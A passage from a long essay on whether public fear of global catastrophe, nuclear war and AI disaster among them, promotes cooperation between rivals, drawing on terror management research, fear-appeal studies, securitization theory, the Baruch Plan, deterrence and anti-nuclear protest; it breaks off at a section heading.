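A warning that everyone may die is also a reminder of one's own death, and some psychologists expect such reminders to make people more hostile to outsiders. According to their terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to the values of their culture and to the belief that they live up to them. Reminding people of death should therefore make them defend that culture more strongly and think worse of its critics. If this is right, campaigns about extinction could strengthen the nationalism they need to overcome. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, note that the theory's advocates use it to explain part of the antagonism between groups, and even war.

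In a 1994 experiment, Greenberg and colleagues asked Americans to imagine either their own death or watching television, and then to judge two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. Thinking about death increased their preference for the pro-American writer. The published evidence looked strong by 2010, when a meta-analysis by Burke, Martens and Faucher found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and defensive reactions like this one.

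*Many Labs 4* repeated the 1994 experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people and found almost no effect. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) say they expected the effect to appear and wanted to know whether expert advice made it easier to reproduce. They randomly assigned about half of the laboratories to design their own version from the published description and the rest to follow a procedure that several of the original researchers had helped to develop. Neither group of laboratories reproduced the result. Overall, people who had thought about death differed from the others by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

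Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, disputed the analysis in 2020. They argued that the project's plan, registered in advance, required at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they dropped the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. Most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect. A result that appears only under some reasonable rules is weak evidence, and this effect would have been small in any case.

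The other objection is that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. At least one of the original researchers said that they would not have run the study at such a time. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect may depend on the political climate. If it does, the theory would be harder to apply to international crises, because those are also tense periods.

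Later work has not settled the matter. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more studies in which reminders of death failed to increase patriotism, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 people online in the United States. Rife and colleagues tested a narrower question with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories across 11 countries, and showed that reminders of death do bring death to mind. This confirms the first step of the theory, but the study did not test hostility. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, and concluded that some real effects probably exist but that many individual findings may be spurious. It advises future researchers to assume a correlation of 0.18, about half the 2010 average. That is equivalent to roughly 0.37 standard deviations, still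 well above the top of the range in Many Labs 4.

Some researchers within the tradition think that death reminders strengthen whatever values people have in mind, so a person thinking about tolerance would become more tolerant. In *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues pooled 64 results on this idea and found an average effect of 0.34, but also signs that selective publication or flexible analysis had inflated it.

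This version of the theory allows that a common danger could make people more peaceful. Pyszczynski, Motyl and colleagues (2012) looked for this effect with climate change in *Drawing Attention to Global Climate Change Decreases Support for War*. They concluded that greater awareness of climate change as a shared threat can reduce support for war and encourage international cooperation "at least under some circumstances". Pacific Standard kept that qualification in its report on the research, *Accepting a Warming Planet Could Cool Urge To Go To War*, and called the evidence tentative.

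The climate change study is the most direct experimental support for the hope that a global danger reduces hostility, but it deserves the same caution as the less hopeful findings. Two of its researchers, Pyszczynski and Hirschberger, also wrote the reply to Many Labs 4, and many effects in this literature have turned out to be smaller than they first seemed. Climate change, like ozone loss, is also an easier case than nuclear weapons or AI, because a person can worry about it without picturing a rival's weapon.

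### When fear leads to action and when it leads to denial

Frightened people may also do nothing. Psychologists have studied this mostly through fear appeals, messages that describe a threat and recommend a way to avoid it, such as warnings about smoking or unprotected sex. In Kim Witte's influential extended parallel process model, people first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out, which researchers together call efficacy. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they stay afraid and try to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, doubting the evidence or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them.

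The best-controlled experiments vary threat and efficacy separately and then measure what people do. *Threatening communication* found only six of them. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations, and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high, by 0.71. So giving people who already felt threatened something effective to do made a larger difference than frightening people who already had something effective to do. With so few studies, the sizes of these effects could easily shift if a few more were added.

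Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, reviewed a much larger collection, of 127 papers, and reached a more favourable view of fear. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Messages worked better if they included a statement about efficacy, but those without one still had some effect, and the researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. Their collection covered attitudes and intentions as well as actions, which may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to make people intend to do something than to make them do it.

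Neither meta-analysis shows that fear builds support for an arms agreement. People who fear nuclear war can't sign a treaty themselves, the way a smoker who fears lung cancer can quit. For dangers like these, efficacy depends on whether people think that governments can be persuaded, that the rival would agree, and that it would keep its word. If a campaigner persuades the public that the danger is enormous and that the other side always cheats, people will feel threatened but won't believe that an agreement would work.

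*Apocalypse Soon?* reports two experiments in which dire messages about global warming led people to deny or discount it, which made them less willing to act on it. The researchers argued that such messages threaten people's belief in a just and orderly world, and that people protect this belief by rejecting the message. They suggested that less dire messages might work better. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no such backfiring across 127 papers, and two experiments can't outweigh that. But climate change is more like a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe than most health risks are, since no individual can prevent it.

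People can also believe a warning but stop feeling anything about it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, called this psychic numbing and thought it also affected people living under the threat of nuclear war. Numbing might help explain why people in surveys rank nuclear war low among their concerns even when they think it could happen, although they may simply have more pressing problems.

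### Fear and anger

News of a danger often makes people angry as well as afraid, and the two emotions affect opinions about opponents differently. Frightened people usually feel uncertain and sense that they have little control, so they are more inclined to take precautions. Anger usually comes with confidence about who is to blame and a belief that one can do something about it, which makes people more inclined to confront the culprit.

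In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) compared how the two emotions affected Americans' views after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They asked a national sample of nearly a thousand people to dwell on aspects of the attacks that made them either afraid or angry. The frightened participants saw greater risks, planned more precautions and were more supportive of a conciliatory policy of building ties with Muslim countries than the angry participants, who were more supportive of deporting foreigners without valid visas.

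In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (2005), Huddy, Feldman and colleagues found a related split in a survey of Americans. People who thought another attack was likely tended to support retaliation, while those who felt anxious tended to be less supportive of military action abroad. Most Americans saw a serious threat, but only a minority felt much anxiety. A poll on whether people believe in a danger would group both kinds of respondent together, even though they wanted different policies.

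These findings partly support the campaigners, since fear does seem to make people more cautious about using force, but it doesn't necessarily make them more cooperative. The anxious Americans in Huddy and colleagues' survey also wanted their country to be less involved in the world, and a frightened public could ask for shelters or missile defences as readily as for a treaty. People's reactions also depend largely on whether they can blame someone for the danger. Nobody is to blame for an asteroid, but people can be angry with a rival over its missiles, and might be over an AI disaster that began in its laboratory. Pictures of the same ruined city could then make people afraid of the technology or angry at the country that built it.

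### From volunteers to heads of government

Nearly all the people in these studies were volunteers or children. They answered questions about a policy or an essay, and their answers had no consequences. A head of government has advisers, secret information and years of practice at hiding or ignoring feelings, and must live with the results of a decision.

*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) pooled 162 comparisons of how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to the same experimental treatment. The two groups responded more similarly than political scientists tend to assume, which makes it harder to dismiss research on the public as irrelevant to leaders. But the elites in such experiments are mostly legislators, officials and other professionals, and researchers can't run these experiments on a president during a crisis.

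Scholars who study leaders' emotions have to rely on letters, memoirs, recordings and the recollections of aides. In *Emotional Choices*, Markwica (2018) uses such sources to argue that fear, anger, hope, pride and humiliation all affected whether Nikita Khrushchev and Saddam Hussein gave way to American threats. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles in the Cuban Missile Crisis, while Saddam stayed in Kuwait in 1990–91 until an American-led coalition drove him out. A leader who fears war may fear humiliation more. The method can mislead, because leaders have reasons to display or invent emotions, and a historian who knows how a crisis ended can easily find feelings to match. Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After* had left him greatly depressed, which is better evidence of what he felt than of why he later signed a treaty.

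In his experiments, Sherif did not try to settle the conflict through the groups' leaders alone, because a leader who gets too far out of step with the group in dealing with the other side loses his following. He thought that shared goals gave leaders room to take bolder steps. The boys at Robbers Cave stopped treating contact with the other side as "betrayal" only after they had worked together several times. A head of government who is privately terrified of a catastrophe may have to open talks with the rival well before the public stops seeing such contact as betrayal.

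## Why governments treat a danger to everyone as a danger from the rival

A leader who fears a catastrophe has to tell the country what is in danger. A president can describe nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity, which suggests limiting every country's arsenal, or as a threat from Moscow, which suggests building more weapons. Political scientists use securitization theory to explain which description prevails.

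### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of the "Copenhagen School" developed the theory in the 1990s. In their account, someone with authority, usually a political leader, declares that something valuable may not survive. If the relevant audience agrees, the leader can take steps that ordinary politics would forbid or delay, such as conscription, secrecy or emergency spending. *A Well-Intentioned Curse*, published by E-International Relations, quotes their description of securitization as a move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

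A danger doesn't have to be real to be treated as a security threat. In 2003 President George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction, which he did not have. Real dangers don't always get that treatment either. McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures*, finds it puzzling that Western governments gave terrorism such a prominent place on their security agendas when climate change is clearly the more fundamental threat to life.

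Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing to be protected is all of humanity rather than one nation. Buzan and Wæver took up this larger scale in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009). Their school had mostly studied states and similar groups, because these easily come to see each other as threats, while claims made on behalf of all humanity struggle to find an audience. The table applies their scheme to nuclear weapons.

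| | National framing | Human framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who declares the threat | Presidents, generals, intelligence agencies | Scientists, campaigners, occasionally a president |
| What is in danger | The country | Humanity |
| Where the danger comes from | The rival's weapons | The weapons, whoever owns them |
| Who must accept the claim | Legislators and voters at home | Governments on both sides of the rivalry |
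| What follows | More weapons, secrecy, alliances | Limits, inspection, perhaps an international authority |

The national framing has a large advantage in the fourth row because a president who warns of the rival has to convince only one country, which already distrusts that rival. Warning of a danger to humanity means convincing at least two countries, including the rival, which may suspect a trick.

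### Rivalry as the deciding factor

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, built a theory on these ideas. In his doctoral dissertation, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023), he asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. He argued that because nobody has the authority to speak for humanity or the power to protect it, the great powers together determine, whether they mean to or not, if the world will treat something as a threat to humanity. Extraordinary measures become possible when they agree that it is one, but when they are rivals, each puts its own power first and fears "the Other" more than the common danger.

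Inside each great power, people who describe the danger as a threat to humanity compete with people who describe it as a threat to the nation. Sears thought that three conditions affect which group wins. The first is whether the distribution of power is stable. A state that is catching up will suspect that a limit is meant to keep it behind, and a state with a temporary lead will hesitate to give it up. The second is which domestic groups influence the government. Generals and weapons laboratories usually have budgets and secret information that worried scientists lack. The third is which threat leaders themselves believe is worse.

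People can accept that a danger threatens everyone and still put the national rivalry first, as Senator Cruz's preference for American killer robots over Chinese ones shows. The more terrible the weapon, the stronger the case for not letting the rival be the only one to have it, so a scientist who accurately describes the horror may help the people who want to build more.

A theory that blames failure on rivalry can become circular, because one sign that states are rivals is that they fail to agree. Sears's three conditions reduce this problem, since a historian can look for them before knowing how the talks ended. But he tested them on only three cases: the control of atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. The AI case is unfinished, and the convention is hard to interpret. President Richard Nixon had already given up American biological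 weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing, so rivals can evidently sign a ban without both putting humanity first.

### The Baruch Plan

Atomic energy is the best test of the three. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, the wartime alliance between Washington and Moscow had barely ended, and the public had seen photographs of Hiroshima. The American government then offered to hand the technology over to an international authority.

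Leo Szilard, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, argued in 1945 that using the bomb without enough military justification would damage American credibility in later arms control, according to The Nation (2025). That September, Secretary of War Henry Stimson advised President Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly, warning that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

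Truman's government chose to work through the United Nations instead. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals. To prepare the American position, the Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. The board's most influential member was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb.

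The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the consultants finished in March, concluded that a ban policed by inspectors would fail. A plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended, and each government would have an incentive to outwit them. The report therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or run every dangerous activity, from mining uranium to enriching it. Governments and companies could still do safe work, such as medical research, under licence. If anyone but the Authority was found enriching uranium, that alone would prove a violation.

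The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and could seize the plants on theirs. The consultants expected this to deter cheating, so they included no punishments. The United States would release its knowledge and give up its bombs in stages, but the consultants left the timetable open.

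Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier with many friends in the Senate, to present the proposal. Baruch softened the idea of international ownership of mines. He also insisted that punishment for violators be swift and certain, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. Acheson objected that punishing a great power meant war, with or without a veto. He thought the new clause would make no one safer and would give Moscow a reason to refuse.

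Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. He told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and that if it failed, "we have damned every man to be the slave of fear" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*). Although he represented a great power, he framed the danger as one to all humanity. But he also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an adequate system of control, including the punishments, was working.

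Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy their existing bombs within three months. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy at the time. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the commission would discuss controls later. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

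Each side had proposed a sequence of steps that put the risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would survey Soviet territory for uranium and the Soviet bomb programme would stop, while the Americans kept their bombs until they were satisfied with the controls. The inspectors would also learn where Soviet industry was, which could help an attacker choose bombing targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would disarm while the Soviet Union could go on working on a bomb in secret. Even if both governments had preferred a world without the bomb, neither wanted to trust the other first.

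Events outside the talks made agreement harder. In February newspapers had revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada that was seeking atomic secrets. On 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the US Navy and Army began testing atomic bombs on a fleet of old ships at Bikini Atoll. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still needed action by the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet position then shifted slightly. In 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspection of declared plants, and in 1948 it offered to sign the ban and the controls at the same time. Neither offer satisfied the Western governments, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

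### What the American public wanted

A lack of public awareness didn't cause the plan to fail. National surveys organised by Cornell University researchers in the summer of 1946 found that nearly every American had heard of the bomb, and most thought there was a real danger that someone would use it against the United States. Only a minority said this worried them greatly.

Their fear did not lead them to favour a single policy. In September 1945 Gallup asked whether the new UN Security Council should control the secret of the bomb or the United States should keep it. About 73% wanted to keep it and 14% preferred the UN. Yet in August 1946, 54% told Gallup they would like to strengthen the UN into a world government with power over the armed forces of all nations, including their own, and 24% were opposed. People may have changed their minds during that year, but the questions also differ.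 It is easier to favour a world government in general than to give the bomb to an organisation in which Moscow has a vote.

A president could have cited either poll. Truman was ambivalent. He allowed the offer to go ahead, but in July 1946 he wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

### Whether any offer could have succeeded

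Critics of Baruch have long argued that Acheson and Lilienthal's version, or Stimson's direct approach, would have had a better chance. Either would have removed a source of friction. Gromyko would have lost his best public argument without the clause on punishment, and the United States would have lost little by pausing the Bikini tests.

These changes would probably not have been enough. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and he seems never to have seriously considered international control. His scientists started up their first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the commission voted. The Acheson–Lilienthal version would have stopped that work and put mines and factories inside the Soviet Union under an international body whose members mostly leaned towards Washington. Stalin's government treated even ordinary economic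 statistics as state secrets. The US Senate was unlikely to ratify anything that gave up the bombs before inspections began. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in the 1970s that neither government was ready to take the risks that the other required.

A weaker agreement, such as a halt to tests or an exchange of information, is harder to rule out. But without inspections, a halt to bomb-making would have relied on Stalin's word, and he was already rushing to build a bomb. Most likely, no offer acceptable to both sides would have prevented the Soviet bomb.

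The failure of the Baruch Plan fits Sears's theory well. The balance of power was shifting, the opponents of sharing had the stronger position in Washington, and Stalin believed that the American monopoly was the threat. The failure also fits a simpler account, in which both governments understood their interests and were better served by racing, whatever words they used. The case doesn't show which explanation is right. If both governments saw the danger, it refutes the claim that a common danger always unites rivals. If Stalin didn't see it, the case shows that one unpersuaded leader can block cooperation even when others are afraid.

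### Russell's advice to threaten war

Bertrand Russell's deep fear of atomic war led him to appeal to humanity in his manifesto with Einstein. Ten years earlier, the same fear had led him to a very different conclusion.

In October 1945 Russell proposed that the United States lead a confederation with a monopoly of atomic weapons and invite the Soviet Union to join. He wrote that if Moscow refused after time to reflect, the conditions for a justifiable war would exist. In the following years he wanted the West to press the Baruch Plan on Stalin under threat of war. He expected Stalin to give way, but he accepted that a threat is useless unless one is ready to carry it out. In a private 1948 letter he wrote that a war, though terrible, would be worth fighting if it produced a world government.

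Russell thought that if many states acquired the bomb, they would sooner or later destroy civilisation. He believed that only an international monopoly could prevent this, and that only the United States could impose one, during the few years before the Soviet Union had its own bombs. He therefore preferred a smaller war soon to a later one that would destroy civilisation. During the 1950s he denied having held this view, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted it and said he didn't regret it.

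Russell's fear stayed the same, but his recommendations changed once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, and later hydrogen bombs. Threatening war then risked the catastrophe he wanted to prevent, so he turned to persuasion and disarmament. His case is hard to reconcile with the expectation that alarm favours cooperation, because he was concerned for humanity as a whole throughout, and for several years that concern led him to recommend an ultimatum.

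### Living with the danger

Most governments settled on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so destructive that no attacker could gain. The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out the idea in 1946, while Baruch's plan was still under negotiation. He argued that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but now had to be to avert them. Deterrence works only if enough weapons survive a surprise attack to strike back and the enemy believes that the victim would use them. It leaves both populations exposed to attack, which gives each government a reason not to strike first.

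Supporters of deterrence want each government to remain terrified of war, but they see no need for rivals to trust each other or give anything up. *How nukes made the world safer* (The Spectator, 2026) makes the popular version of this case, crediting nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war. In *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, Considine (2025) observes that supporters of deterrence and of disarmament both argue from survival, the former because they think the weapons protect people and the latter because they think the weapons endanger them. Stronger warnings that survival is at stake therefore give neither camp a reason to change its mind.

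Survival here usually means the survival of a state. Considine cites the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". This left open the possibility that a state may lawfully endanger everyone to save itself.

If leaders had accepted deterrence theory, mutual fear should at least have calmed the competition, because two states that can each destroy the other have little to gain from more warheads. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) accepts the theory's central insight, that almost no political goal was worth a thermonuclear war, but argues that the theory has failed to explain much of what the United States did with its weapons over nearly eight decades. Despite the overwhelming common danger, American governments kept competing and built missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet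 missiles in their silos, which makes sense only for a country that still hopes for an advantage.

Some researchers want to move the argument away from this choice between keeping nuclear weapons and abolishing them. A Carnegie Endowment book (2025) accepts deterrence for now and asks the nuclear powers to reduce the risks of deliberate and accidental use. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about nuclear weapons and military AI, is more critical of this trend. It reports that visions of apocalypse increasingly go together with managing risks and limiting who has the technology, at the expense of disarmament or preventive bans.

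### How a temporary answer becomes permanent

Deterrence may also have made the human framing harder to revive later. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears's work to explain how states adopt a technology that could destroy them and then cannot give it up.

Part of the explanation is that people disagreed about how to respond to the bomb when it was new. Scientists and many politicians thought it endangered humanity and called for international control or even world government, but others did not think such measures were necessary. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and industries had formed around the weapon. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, before anyone can be sure what harm it will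 do, and has become difficult to control by the time the harm is obvious.

The other part of the explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to provide a benefit. Many people believe that they make major wars rarer, though a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A president in office for four years faces a risk of about 4%, and may reasonably worry more about the economy. If every government accepts the same yearly risk, the chance of failure over 300 years is about 95%. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because living people get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations, who have no vote.

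The same invented figure shows why history can't settle the argument about deterrence. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one from 1949 to 2026 would still be 46%. The absence of nuclear war over that period is what one would expect if deterrence were very safe, but it would be unsurprising even if deterrence were dangerous.

Lock-in is a matter of degree. Walker (2020) lists several terms social scientists use for it, including entrapment and path dependence, and all of them mean that change is very hard but still possible. South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since its peak in the 1980s. But no state has given up its last weapon while it faced a nuclear-armed rival that kept its own. The article on lock-in predicts that climate engineering will follow the same pattern, and possibly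 AI. The comparison with AI is weaker because some researchers expect its danger to pass once they learn to control very capable systems, whereas nuclear weapons remain dangerous as long as they exist.

### Time, identity and the state

Two other explanations trace the obstacle to the nature of states themselves. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that a sovereign state assumes it will exist indefinitely. Warnings that humanity may soon end contradict this assumption, so they tend to turn into demands to replace the system of states, as they did in the 1940s with calls for world government. Officials who work within that system respond by "eternalizing" the threat, which means interpreting it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this pattern in the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate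 talks of 1987–1992.

Their argument helps explain why officials so often respond to warnings of extinction with plans to manage the danger. But officials also had more ordinary reasons to prefer managing the bomb to abolishing it, as the dispute between Baruch and Gromyko shows. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which disarmament was plainly in both rivals' interests but officials rejected it because they could not imagine an end.

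Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear states want "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are, as well as physical safety. Britain or Russia may see the bomb as part of being a great power, and disarming would then feel like a loss even if it made the country safer. He thinks identity could also favour disarmament, because a liberal state that threatens to burn cities contradicts its own values. He prefers "common security", in which rivals seek safety together rather than against each other. The idea goes back to a commission that the Swedish politician Olof Palme chaired in the early 1980s.

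Lewis-Jones accepts that governments will protect humanity only if they come to see it as protecting themselves. He cites some evidence for this from an American war game about Taiwan, in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Such results could strengthen appeals to national interest like the one Brakel makes about AI. But a government that thinks in national terms may look first for a national remedy.

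### Who would speak for humanity

Even if governments came to treat such dangers as threats to humanity, the result might not be benign. Sears had proposed that security policy should protect humanity rather than nations. In response, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue in *Existential security* that the language of security comes from the national state and brings with it that state's practices, including emergency powers and a division between friends and enemies. They expect that a small elite from the strongest countries would decide what counts as a threat to humanity and which measures it justifies, and that this elite's own interests could be mistaken for everyone's.

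They also warn that an emergency declared over a risk may never end. A threat is close and specific, so the emergency ends when the threat does, but a risk is the possibility of some future harm, and there is always another one. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the entire planet in case anyone builds something catastrophic. Martin, in *Climate Change and Global Security*, describes similar worries in national politics, where critics associate securitization with stronger executives, secrecy and a weaker rule of law.

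The Baruch Plan gives this objection some historical support. Stalin saw the proposed Authority as American power under an international name, and the votes in the commission did not change his mind. Russell's plan openly relied on American power, since it called for a monopoly backed by threats of war. When a great power speaks for humanity, a rival has reason to ask who will run the inspections.

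One reply is that treating the bomb as a national matter also concentrated power. Under Truman, the United States created the system in which only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, according to LSE's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026). Congress also placed atomic research under strict secrecy in 1946. It is hard to imagine a greater concentration of power than one person's authority to start a nuclear war, so critics have to compare a global authority with this arrangement rather than with ordinary democratic politics.

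Lewis-Jones makes such a comparison in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, a conference paper. He draws on the political theorist Rita Floyd, who holds that emergency measures can be morally justified only if the threat is real. He argues that nuclear war passes this test, while many of the threats governments invoke to justify deterrence are symbolic. He admits that protecting humanity by force has its own risks and that any harm would be felt worldwide, but he is willing to consider a world government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. His reply counters the claim that protecting humanity is dangerous, but it does little to show that rivals would agree on who should hold the monopoly, which was the problem in 1946.

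Rivals may also be able to cooperate without declaring an emergency. The Copenhagen scholars generally preferred "desecuritization", which means moving an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary bargaining. Two governments that stop treating every enemy missile as a mortal threat can negotiate over numbers and inspections much as they would over fishing rights. Lewis-Jones objects that this leaves the weapons in place, so the danger to humanity continues. He is right, but such agreements require far less of rivals, since neither has to trust an authority above them both. Public alarm could help start this bargaining by making the existing course politically risky for leaders, but it could also make bargaining harder if it keeps the rival's missiles in the news as a reason to arm.

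## How public concern reaches decisions about arms

Public alarm can make a leader's course politically risky only if people act on it. During the Cold War, most people who thought a nuclear war was a real possibility did nothing about it.

### Expecting a war and worrying about prices

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of American adults. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske combined the estimates and concluded that people were in effect giving themselves one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack. A cancer diagnosis with those odds would upset most people badly, but they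 seldom worried about nuclear war. In polls, 77% supported a freeze on both superpowers' nuclear weapons, but most never signed a petition, wrote to a politician or gave money to a campaign.

Howard Schuman and colleagues asked Americans why they had not chosen nuclear war as the most important danger facing the country. The most common answer, according to their 1986 account, which Rendall quotes, was that nuclear war was "something to worry about for the distant future", while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were problems now. Others said they could do nothing about it. A crisis or a film can make the danger feel closer to the first group, but people who feel powerless need some reason to think that governments will listen.

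In a survey of University of New Hampshire students that Rendall describes, 44% thought there was at least an even chance of nuclear war before the year 2000, but only 12% were involved in anything related to the arms race. Fiske points out that most people do little in politics beyond voting, whatever the issue, but general apathy can't explain this survey, because more than half of the students said they were involved in social and political causes such as human rights and the environment. Fiske's *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) links antinuclear activism to people's belief that they can influence politics and to how prominent the issue is in their minds. The link could run in either direction, since joining a campaign may make people feel effective.

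How high an issue ranks also depends on how the question is worded. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick found that Americans rarely mentioned global warming or the environment when asked for the most important problem. When the researchers asked other people which problem would be the most serious in the future if nobody did anything to stop it, global warming and the environment were the most common answers. Answers to the second question show that people care about slow dangers, but politicians who want to win the next election have more reason to heed answers to the first.

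The gap between believing that nuclear war is a danger and treating it as a priority persisted after the Cold War. In November 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, 69% of 2,538 American adults said they were concerned about a nuclear war within five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In spring 2022, Americans had named inflation as the country's top problem by a wide margin. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Survey* (2023), 21% of Americans wanted to be more involved in nuclear policy, while 34% had no desire to be, including 43% of people under 30. Polls may also create some of the concern they measure. Rendall cites a survey in which 80% of Europeans agreed at least partly that the prospect of nuclear war frightened them, but 39% agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about it.

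Most explanations of this gap date from the 1980s. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found 256 relevant studies published since the Cold War, but many did not build on each other.

### How protest can change policy

A minority that ranks the danger high can still influence a government. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf joined the American campaign for a nuclear freeze as a student and later studied whether such campaigns had worked. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) describes several ways they can work.

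Campaigners can mobilise enough people to make politicians fear for their seats. They don't need a majority, because a small group that votes on one issue can decide a close election. Campaigners can also work with sympathetic members of Congress. A president who needs their votes for a new missile may then have to offer arms talks in return, even if most voters are thinking about something else.

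Public concern can also affect decisions less visibly, through officials. Those who already favour talks can point to the protests when they argue with colleagues who don't, and they may take up activists' analysis and proposals. Randall Forsberg, who founded the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies, tried to combine the two by supplying officials with information and writing proposals simple enough to win public support.

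Knopf found that protest mattered most at the beginning and end of the arms control process. It could push a government into talks, as the freeze campaign did under Reagan, or lead it to put one proposal ahead of others, as the campaign against nuclear testing did under Eisenhower. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the terms. They could matter again when a president needed help to get a treaty through the Senate.

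These patterns could still be coincidence. A tense arms race frightens the public and also gives governments their own reasons to negotiate, so protests and talks might increase together even if neither caused the other. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, addressed this problem with case studies and a statistical analysis of American willingness to enter strategic arms talks. He found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek talks. But the analysis can only rule out other causes that it measured well, and the United States made few such decisions during the Cold War.

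Records from inside government can provide stronger evidence. Coincidence would be unlikely if officials changed their position after the protests grew, while Soviet forces and offers stayed the same, and cited the protests as the reason in their private papers. Memoirs are less useful, because a former official may want to seem responsive to the public or to deny having given in to it. Comparisons also help, such as between two similar weapons when only one drew protests. Knopf's finding that protest had little influence on the terms of agreements slightly strengthens his case, because we would expect a general thaw that caused both the protests and the talks to have softened negotiating positions too. The finding also suggests that his past as a campaigner did not lead him to credit protest with everything.

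Knopf has since speculated that protest may also educate leaders. When arms control reaches the agenda, officials have to prepare briefings, and a president who reads them may learn what the weapons would do.

### Experiments on legislators and voters

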